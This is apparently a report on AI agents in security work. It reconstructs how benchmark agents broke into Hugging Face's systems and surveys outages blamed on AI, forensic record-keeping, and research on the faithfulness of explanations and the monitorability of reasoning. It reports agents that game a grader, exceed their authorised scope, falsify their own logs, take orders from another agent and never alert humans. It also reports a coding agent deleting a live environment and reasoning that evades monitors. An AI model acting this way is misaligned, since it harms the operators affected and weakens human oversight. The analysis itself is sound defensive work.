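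| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the shared service, and staff found that someone or something had taken control of it | OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It locked the remaining agents out |
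| 16 July | Hugging Face still did not know who was responsible | It disclosed the breach and said it had told the police |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the runs, and announced its involvement on 21 July |

OpenAI took 23 days after the June alert to find the link with Hugging Face. It acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. It had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before acting, but it was not using them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may overstate how well the monitoring would catch future incidents, because OpenAI used lessons from this one to improve the monitors in its retrospective review.

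### What the records revealed about the agents' reasons

Hugging Face could reconstruct much of what happened but not why. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company recovered more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible, but did not know which model was involved. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the benchmark.

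Wijk and Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research had much better records. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, which can be an unreliable guide to how a model reached a decision. They examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven had written that they wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 that they wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scoring program was the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30, though the two were often hard to separate. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

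Early on, agents found a forbidden shortcut to the correct flags. After reading the benchmark's public paper, they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they had found each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version did not check this, and the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. The attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores, so someone who knew exactly how OpenAI awarded points would have had no reason to predict it.

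In the transcripts, agents also recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some refused to take part and others dropped particular tactics, but such objections rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

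Most of these transcripts lacked some activity, and about 7% contained commands that agents had falsified in small experiments with altering their own logs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The three researchers also had too little time in their six days on OpenAI's premises to read all the transcripts, which were very long and numbered more than a thousand. They left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Those agents made errors and often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and the researchers could not rule out that they were being deliberately deceptive. A security team that kept every log could still find an incident opaque, because it would depend on another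 model to read the logs.

### The dispute over the cause

Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, argues that the "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do" in an environment with very lax security. He says they communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, calls the incident negligence and rejects the idea of a highly capable AI going rogue. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* reports both views and notes that Guerrero-Saade sits on an OpenAI advisory council. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argues that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

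OpenAI's findings support much of this criticism. Attempts to probe the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messaging began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. The model's behaviour also depended on its instructions and control software. When OpenAI later added those from ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym fell, with the largest reduction more than 100-fold.

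The missed warnings support the charge of lax security better than the environment's design does. OpenAI says it had tested the isolation and that agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. But staff let an ExploitGym run continue after the June alert pointed to it.

Other evidence fits less well with the claim that agents did "exactly" what training had taught them. OpenAI trained agents to cooperate on shared tasks, whereas these agents had different tasks and no permission to communicate. Some ran experiments for the group at the expense of their own chances of success, which a reward for completing their own task does not obviously explain. AISI's case involved another company's model and a different environment, and the behaviour went further than AISI had anticipated.

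The two explanations are largely compatible. Training can produce a habit that unexpectedly appears in a new setting, and poor security can then let it do damage. How much each contributed remains unsettled. OpenAI says only that the reinforced probing "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the model's training. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work.

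### What the dispute means for defensive work

If Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right, an operator can remove most of the risk with ordinary engineering. The operator would restrict the agent's network access and credentials, monitor the agent while it runs and stop it if an alarm goes off. The operator would also need to know what behaviour the supplier had rewarded in training, which suppliers rarely disclose. After fixing the environment and testing it, the operator could reasonably give the agent more authority.

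A security operations centre can't isolate an agent as completely as a laboratory can, because an agent that responds to intrusions needs access to live systems, where it will come across passwords and administrator accounts.

If the behaviour was mainly unexpected, good test results justify much less trust in the agent. Engineers can forbid only the actions they think of, and AISI had not thought to forbid deceiving strangers on the internet. A guard that permits only a short list of actions and blocks everything else is safer. The operator would keep that list short even after months without trouble, because the next task might be the first one the agent cannot complete.

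A defensive agent could be given a task that it can't complete within its rules. For example, it might be told to restore a hospital's booking system when the only working fix requires an account it has no permission to use. Whichever explanation is right, the agent needs an acceptable way to report failure, and its tests should include tasks like this one.

Operators also need to control who can authorise an action. At Hugging Face, one agent paused to consider whether it had permission, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. A security operations centre that runs several agents should accept approvals only through a channel that no agent can write to.

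## Outages blamed on AI in 2025 and 2026

An operator who lets an AI agent change live systems needs to be able to tell, after an outage, whether the agent caused it. In February 2026, Amazon and some of its own employees gave conflicting accounts of a December 2025 outage that followed changes made by an AI agent. In November 2026, AI was suspected in two much larger failures, but the evidence so far points to ordinary software and network equipment in both.

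### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

Kiro is an AI coding agent from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. In mid-December 2025, engineers let it change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to sources in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, and the service was disrupted for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers did not ask for it.

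Amazon replied the next day, blaming a misconfigured role that granted broader permissions than it should have. It argued that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. The disruption affected only the AWS Cost Explorer service in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. The Decoder reports that the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but didn't say how long it lasted.

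Three employees also told the Financial Times that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the earlier incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, but later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false" in its published reply. These statements are compatible if the earlier incident occurred but disrupted only internal work.

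Entries in public databases of AI incidents summarise press coverage without independently confirming it, so they do little to settle the matter. A summary in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), labelled as AI-generated, describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although the Financial Times had reported that engineers allowed them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* gives both accounts.

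### Could a person have done the same?

Amazon is right that a person with the same access role could have deleted the environment. A narrower role would have prevented Kiro from deleting it, whatever the model's output. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which should catch dangerous changes by both people and agents.

A person could have made the same mistake, but an agent may be more likely to make it. For example, if engineers with excessive permissions wrongly delete a live environment once in 10,000 changes, and agents with the same permissions do so once in 1,000, then 10,000 changes would cause one outage if engineers made them and ten if agents did. Using agents would account for the nine extra outages.

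Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the newspaper reports no figures to support this. The two examples from Amazon employees do not establish a rate either. Amazon could test the claim by giving Kiro and a group of engineers the same repair task many times in a copy of the system, and counting how often each deleted it.

Excessive permissions explain only why the deletion succeeded. An AWS spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that developers choose which actions it may take. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in these outages engineers had let the AI "resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests that Kiro was set up to act without asking. Amazon did not say in its reply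 whether anyone approved the deletion. If no approval was required, Kiro's settings were at fault as well as the role's permissions.

The evidence therefore supports Amazon's claim that poor access control was a necessary part of the failure, but it does not show that the AI was irrelevant. The same senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Engineers could predict that an unsupervised agent with wide permissions would eventually break something, even if they could not predict which action Kiro would take.

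### AI-assisted code and the PocketOS deletion

Four severe incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In one incident, shoppers could not check out or see their account information or product prices for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" over recent months.

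Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. It blamed an engineering team's error, which its systems had allowed to spread too widely. Fortune (2026) also cites a CNBC report that the reference to AI was deleted from the document before the meeting. Amazon might have been correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment, so the deletion does not show what caused the incidents.

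An AI-assisted change also differs from an action by an agent. If a model helps to write a faulty program, engineers can usually find the fault by rerunning the program, without examining the model. They need the model's records only to learn why it wrote the faulty code. In the Kiro case, by contrast, the agent's decision to delete the environment was part of the failure.

In April 2026, the founder of PocketOS, a software company, said that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's database. This is one party's account. An investigator would need the agent's logs and the hosting service's record of the deletion command and the credentials that authorised it to check whether the agent issued the command and whether anyone had given it permission.

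### The Microsoft 365 outage

On 12 November 2026, Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services began to fail. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries. Hospitals in Britain cancelled some operations, and staff at some sites went back to paper records. The Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

The outage took down Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, along with email, and also affected Anthropic and OpenAI. It came four months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and US flights stopped the day after the outage. These events gave reason to wonder whether AI was involved, but Copilot depends on the same network as other Microsoft services, so its failure was not evidence that AI had caused the outage.

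Microsoft soon said that the outage was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible for Copilot and agents, gave a fuller explanation on 16 November. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that he described a hidden defect in the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft 365. A fix that Microsoft began installing in July had introduced the defect, which caused no trouble for more than three months.

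The fault involved lock contention, according to *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site Mynavi News. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared part of a program. Tasks that need the same lock have to queue, and a server with more processor cores can run more tasks that compete for it. Microsoft had tested the change mainly on older machines with fewer cores, and with different traffic.

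The failure developed as follows:

1. About 14% of the servers' capacity was already out of service.
2. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft Teams moved its traffic to the servers that also handled email.
3. Traffic in North America reached its daily peak, and the extra load triggered the defect. Some servers stopped responding.
4. Microsoft's software redirected their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed for the same reason.
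5. Barriers that should have confined the failure to one group of servers did not work, because of a separate fault.

In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. If total traffic stays the same and spreads evenly, losing 14% of capacity increases the load on each remaining server by about 16% (1/0.86), and losing 80% raises it to five times the normal load (1/0.20). Redirecting traffic, which normally protects a service from a broken machine, spread this outage because the other servers had the same defect (a common-cause failure).

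Recovery was slow because restarted servers immediately received the backlog of requests and failed again. Engineers could not fix the fault by undoing the latest update, because the fault was months old. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes how they removed servers in groups, restarted them, installed the correction, restarted them again and returned them to service. Microsoft Teams recovered sooner than the email service because it could move to other infrastructure and the email service could not.

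The technical evidence against AI involvement is stronger than Microsoft's early denial. The July defect and the later changes in load explain the outage without AI, and Microsoft restored service by reverting the code. The preliminary report ruled out AI agents, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*, and El Cronista says the final report ruled out the use of AI tools. The second denial is broader, because a coding assistant could contribute to a fault months before an outage even if no AI agent was active on the day.

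This conventional system was unpredictable in the same sense as an AI system. Microsoft's tests did not cover the hardware and traffic involved in real use, and three months of normal service made the system seem more reliable than it was. Microsoft now plans to divide the servers into smaller groups and change how it redistributes traffic, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Those changes could limit the damage from a future defect even if testing misses it.

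### The US ground stop and the Chase failure

On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide from about 3.30pm to 8.15pm Eastern time, after its communications network became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Controllers still had some radio frequencies and radar data, which they used to guide the aircraft to safe landings.

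The network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed its older equipment. The FAA suspected sites in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router, and Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked both sites. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that technicians had done the same kind of maintenance "thousands of times", according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

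The next day, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) notes that investigators had not yet identified the defective equipment. Bedford could therefore report only that nobody had found a link to AI.

On 30 November, L3Harris said more specifically that two types of router were incompatible and that moving a circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) reports that the company has asked the manufacturer for a software change. This explanation fits the flood of traffic and the recovery after the two sites were blocked, and it comes from the contractor that did the work. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites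 an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry who said that there was still no final determination.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, also had a technology failure in November. IBTimes Australia lists it among the month's major failures, along with problems at AWS. Their timing does not show that the failures had a common cause, or that AI was involved in any of them. To link the bank's failure to the others, an investigator would need to find a shared supplier, software component or network fault.

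Reports of the two larger November failures also give conflicting details.

| Detail | Reported versions | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the Microsoft outage | 23 hours 50 minutes in IBTimes Australia; more than 24 hours in IBTimes UK; nearly 36 hours until Microsoft declared it resolved, from the times in IBTimes Australia and El Cronista | Most service returned before Microsoft closed the incident |
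| Location of the 80% of servers that failed | The whole group of servers in Business Standard; North America in El Cronista | The later report may have used a narrower count |
| Reason for the missing 14% of capacity | An unrelated issue in Business Standard; planned maintenance in El Cronista | Microsoft may have revised or clarified its account |
| Flights cancelled on 13 November | 12,462 from the FAA and 9,132 from the tracking service FlightAware, both in Military & Aerospace Electronics | The counts may cover different airlines, since the FAA's figure for major airlines alone was 9,082 |

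Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) confirms that planned maintenance had reduced capacity, so the preliminary account was at least incomplete. The FAA also cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause every cancellation. None of these differences is evidence for or against AI involvement.

### CrowdStrike and the value of a repeatable fault

Conventional software can fail on a large scale even when the fault is repeatable. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines.

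CrowdStrike traced the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the software. The update required Falcon to examine a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mistake because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it.

The cause was much easier to establish because engineers could load the same file on a test machine, watch the machine crash and confirm that a corrected version worked. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but staff had to fix many computers by hand because the machines crashed each time they started.

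Some conventional faults are harder to reproduce. Microsoft's defect appeared only under a combination of hardware and load that the company's standard tests did not create. Once engineers know such conditions, they can recreate them and test a fix. An AI agent, however, may act differently even when engineers recreate every condition they know about.

### Why an AI incident may not happen twice

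Responders investigating a conventional fault expect the same input to produce the same bad output, so they can check a repair by repeating the test. Microsoft contrasts this with AI, where a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. Random sampling is one reason, and rounding differences can change an answer even when sampling is off.

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a live environment in 1% of its attempts at a repair task. An investigator who repeats the task 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing the deletion (0.99^100). It takes 299 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

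1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95

A repair is just as hard to verify. If the agent completes 299 attempts after the repair without a deletion, the investigator can be 95% confident only that the deletion rate is below about 1%. An organisation that runs the task 10,000 times a year could still have nearly 100 deletions. By contrast, CrowdStrike's engineers could learn a great deal from a single test of the corrected file.

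These calculations hold only if the investigator can recreate the original situation. The supplier may have changed the model since the incident, the agent may have deleted files that influenced its decision, and the latest backup may lack changes made to the system before the failure. A replay that does not reproduce the failure is therefore weak evidence that the agent was not responsible.

NIST's Internal Report 8621, published in November 2026, discusses the problem of reproducing AI incidents. It summarises a workshop in May with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and other organisations. ExecutiveGov reports that participants said varying outputs make forensic investigation harder. They also warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent.

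The report collects expert views and does not measure how often investigations fail. According to MeriTalk, NIST concludes that procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute also warns that existing incident-response frameworks do not adequately cover "unobservable decision rationales". Its own framework treats incidents as inevitable and emphasises detecting them early to limit the damage.

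### Records an investigator needs

Investigators can often establish what an agent did without reproducing its behaviour. A log might show that the agent read a fault report at 10.01, requested a deletion at 10.03 and received confirmation at 10.04. If the service failed a minute later and nothing else had changed, the log would be strong evidence that the deletion caused the outage, though it would not explain why the agent requested the deletion.

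Participants in the NIST workshop emphasised keeping detailed records of models, data, agents, infrastructure, identities and outside suppliers. They also discussed keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use. The table shows how these records apply to an outage like Kiro's.

| Record | What it could help an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether a repeat test uses the same system |
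| Prompts and data sources | What people asked the agent to do and what information it used |
| Outputs and tool use | What the agent proposed, which commands it issued and when |
| Identities and permissions | Whether a person or an agent acted, and who had allowed it |
| Infrastructure and outside services | Whether another component had already failed |

The identity record is especially important when an agent works with an engineer's permissions. If both use the same account, the log may show only that the account deleted the environment, and the company might be unable to tell a manual mistake from an agent's decision. Workshop participants called for better management of the accounts and credentials that agents use. A separate identity for each agent would help investigators and let staff withdraw the agent's access without locking out the engineer.

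Participants also wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of activity inside an AI system that conventional monitoring does not capture. These records could show that an agent misunderstood its task. But written reasoning can be misleading, so the record of commands is still better evidence of what happened.

Keeping all this information also creates risks. A prompt from a security investigation may contain passwords, personal data or details of an unfixed vulnerability. Deleting prompts quickly protects these details, but may destroy the only evidence of what information the agent had. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants recognised this conflict.

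The operator may also lack access to important records. A model provider could hold the version history while a cloud company holds the activity logs, and the customer may deal with them only through a reseller. Workshop participants therefore recommended contracts that cover audit rights, incident notification and access to evidence. Amazon was unusually well placed to investigate Kiro because it supplied the agent and ran the affected service. A power company using a hosted agent would probably have to ask several suppliers for the same information.

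NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The Kiro outage would fit better in the second part, since nobody has suggested that an attacker was involved. NIST has set no deadlines for the work.

Even if records improved, it would still matter who examined them. Amazon, Microsoft and L3Harris each supplied much of the public explanation for a failure in which they had a commercial interest. In September 2026, US Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill that would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. The board would have no regulatory powers, but independent investigators could check a company's explanation against its logs.

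## Whether explanations help operators and investigators

Logs can show an investigator that an AI system closed an alert or deleted a server, but not why. Developers try to show why by providing explanations, which buyers often ask for as the remedy for opacity. An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what drove the model's output, and useful if people make better decisions with it than without it.

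An explanation can be faithful to the model without being useful to an analyst, or useful without being faithful. Suppose a detector flags a PDF because its pages are US Letter size, which happened to correlate with malicious files in the training data. An explanation that names the page size is faithful, but it doesn't help an analyst decide whether the file is malicious. An explanation that points to a suspicious script might lead the analyst to the right answer even if the script played no part in the model's calculation.

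### Four kinds of explanation

| Kind | How developers produce it | Why it may be unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output | The estimate may be unstable or credit the wrong features |
| Simpler substitute model | Train a readable model to imitate the opaque one | The two models may differ on new data |
| Interpretable model | Make the decision itself with a readable model, such as a short decision tree | It is faithful by design, because the explanation is the actual calculation |
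| Written reasoning | Have an LLM write out its steps before or after it answers | The text may omit real reasons or include invented ones |

Trustee's decision trees are substitutes for the models they explain. Its tree for VPN traffic matched every output of the original model on one dataset but was still misleading. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it needs no substitute, but it can still be wrong. The linear Android detectors, for example, had learned to treat a shop's web address as a sign that an app was safe.

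Attribution needs a rule for dividing credit among features. One method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank input x′, moves gradually to the real input x and adds up how strongly the output f responds to each feature along the way:

r(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂f/∂x(i) dα, with α from 0 to 1 and the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Suppose a detector computes its score by multiplying two features, one for whether a PDF contains a script and one for whether the script runs on opening. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the score is 1 only when both are 1. At the point (α, α) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for each feature is α. Integrating α from 0 to 1 gives each feature a credit of 0.5. This attribution is mathematically correct, but an analyst might misread it to mean that removing the script would halve the score, when it would reduce the score to zero.

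Other methods do not need access to the network's weights. LIME switches features off at random, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP does much the same but weights the trials differently to estimate each feature's fair share of the output. In both methods, the simple model applies only to cases similar to the one being explained.

### How faithful attribution is in security

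*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six attribution methods on four neural networks: two that detected Android malware, one that detected malicious PDFs and one that found vulnerabilities in program code. The researchers deleted the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much support for the original verdict remained. If a method is faithful, that support should fall quickly. They also ran each method three times on the same inputs and compared the top features. The results are averages across the four networks.

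| Method | Needs the weights? | Support remaining (lower is better) | Overlap between runs | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.431 | 100% | 0.3 seconds |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Yes | 0.454 | 100% | 0.05 seconds |
| Simple gradients | Yes | 0.600 | 100% | 0.005 seconds |
| LIME | No | 0.582 | 35% | 0.2 seconds |
| LEMNA | No | 0.702 | 29% | 3 minutes |
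| SHAP | No | 0.823 | 28% | 4.8 seconds |

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output and divides the score among the parts of each layer, keeping the total constant. LEMNA, designed for security, fits a mixture of linear models.

Some results were much worse than the averages. On the Android network that reads an app's raw instructions, two LIME runs on the same app shared only about two of their top 50 features. On the other Android network, methods that switch features off at random often returned an empty explanation for harmless apps, because removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. Methods also contradicted each other. For one piece of vulnerable code, integrated gradients marked a function call as evidence for the warning, while LIME marked the same call as evidence against it.

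The deletion test is imperfect because a file without its main features may not resemble any real file, and that alone could lower the network's score. The differences between repeated runs are stronger evidence, since an analyst can't rely on a list of reasons that changes whenever the software recalculates it.

A customer may be unable to use the better explanation methods, which require weights that the supplier keeps secret. Warnecke and colleagues trained copies of two networks on the original networks' outputs and explained the copies instead. Each copy shared some of its top ten features with its original, about 70% for one Android detector and 55% for the PDF detector.

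In all four datasets, the explanations helped the researchers discover features unrelated to security that strongly influenced the verdicts. The PDF detector, for example, used the number of US Letter boxes in a document. In one family of Android malware, by contrast, the instructions the explanations highlighted came from the code that intercepted text messages and calls, so the network had learned something relevant. Developers can use such findings before they release a detector. The experiment did not test whether the explanations helped analysts judge individual alerts.

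### When explanations make people accept wrong advice

Many earlier experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it was helping. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would therefore have looked like an improvement. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 87.0%.

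Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test, with bonuses for correct answers. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or a short written argument. Each condition had about 100 participants after screening.

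On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant improvement over confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

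Book reviews were an exception: explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. People could spot its mistakes more easily there, which may have made them more cautious. Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the reviews, one of the researchers selected convincing phrases by hand, and these did no better than the software's highlights.

Online workers judging reviews are a poor stand-in for security analysts. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) used a more relevant task, auditing alerts about attacks on drone networks. The 57 participants had experience with AI but were not necessarily security analysts. Each reviewed the same 20 alerts, 14 of which the detector had classified correctly. One group saw only the detector's verdicts. Another had a dashboard showing attributions and examples of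 changes to the data that would have reversed the verdict. The rest could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct first judgements kept when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved overall accuracy, but anyone who accepted all 20 of the detector's verdicts would have scored 70%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from people agreeing more often with a detector that was usually right. The same habit would be harmful in a SOC where most alerts are false. The chatbot group agreed with the detector most and abandoned the largest number of correct judgements, but the significance tests compared all three groups together and did not test the chatbot against the dashboard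 separately.

According to research described in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), people may treat an explanation as a sign of competence without assessing its content. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites similar findings that people tend to believe long written explanations if they sound plausible. This would explain the results of the chatbot, which turned the technical findings into fluent prose.

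One remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) warn that such measures can cause the opposite problem, especially among experienced analysts who already distrust AI. Their tool suggests which data to examine and shows the evidence for and against each kind of attack, but doesn't recommend a verdict. In a test with 13 non-experts, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. The result is promising, but participants received the data suggestions and the explanations together, so the test can't show how much the explanations contributed.

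### What analysts and plant operators need

The analysts whom Banstola and colleagues studied wanted evidence they could check. At first, the researchers' agent described in words what it had found in the security tools. The descriptions were correct, but analysts did not want to rely on them, and one repeated every search by hand. In the first four weeks, analysts used the agent on only three of the 108 tickets in the study. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots of the original pages, and analysts kept at least some screenshots in 90% of the later tickets. The researchers and analysts also changed the agent's instructions during the study, so the screenshots may not explain all the increased use.

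The analysts kept the agent's findings more often than its conclusions, perhaps because the findings were easier to check. They reused at least part of its text in 98 tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 72. In 15 cases where the agent was uncertain about a type of network tunnel, the analysts, who knew that students often set up such tunnels, closed the alerts as harmless. Nobody independently checked the analysts' verdicts, so the disagreements show that the analysts exercised judgement, but not that they were right.

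The agent also once named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. An analyst discovered that the agent had made it up by asking where the address had come from. If the draft had linked each claim to its source, the analyst would not have needed to ask.

There is less evidence about plant operators. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), AI decision support in grid control rooms is still at an early stage. GridOptions, one of the first such tools in use, gives operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and lets them choose. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) found that LLMs could produce well-written but wrong explanations in an energy-grid setting.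 It did not test whether operators would believe these explanations.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) simulated the control room of a formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, most of them young and all with some training in chemical engineering. Only one of the four groups had AI support, so the design can measure the value of the support as a whole but not how much the explanations add. The agencies that wrote the guidance on AI in operational technology have doubts about explainability tools.

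### Written reasoning as evidence

An LLM's written reasoning is easier to read than other kinds of explanation, but harder to check. Researchers often test it by adding a cue to a question, such as a remark that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer, faithful reasoning should mention the cue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used this method and found that models trained to reason step by step disclosed the cue much more often than conventional models.

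In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint and found that the models often used one without disclosing it. How often a model discloses a hint can depend heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model's reasoning mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

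That difference matters to an investigator. Suppose an attacker may have planted text in a log, and the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that it influenced an agent's verdict. The agent's reasoning doesn't mention the text. If the agent would disclose such an influence 94.6% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%:

0.5 × 0.054 / (0.5 × 0.054 + 0.5) ≈ 0.05

If the agent would disclose the influence only 2% of the time, its omission from the reasoning barely lowers the chance that the influence existed, from 50% to 49.5%. Both calculations assume that the agent never reports an influence that did not exist. The investigator usually won't know which disclosure rate applies, so an omission is weak evidence that there was no influence.

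A model's written reasoning can also include steps it never performed. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases in which the model had made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given. Nothing in the text showed that the reasoning was made up.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the accompanying model card described the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

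The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they do not show how often its reasoning is misleading in ordinary use. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. Even so, it concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

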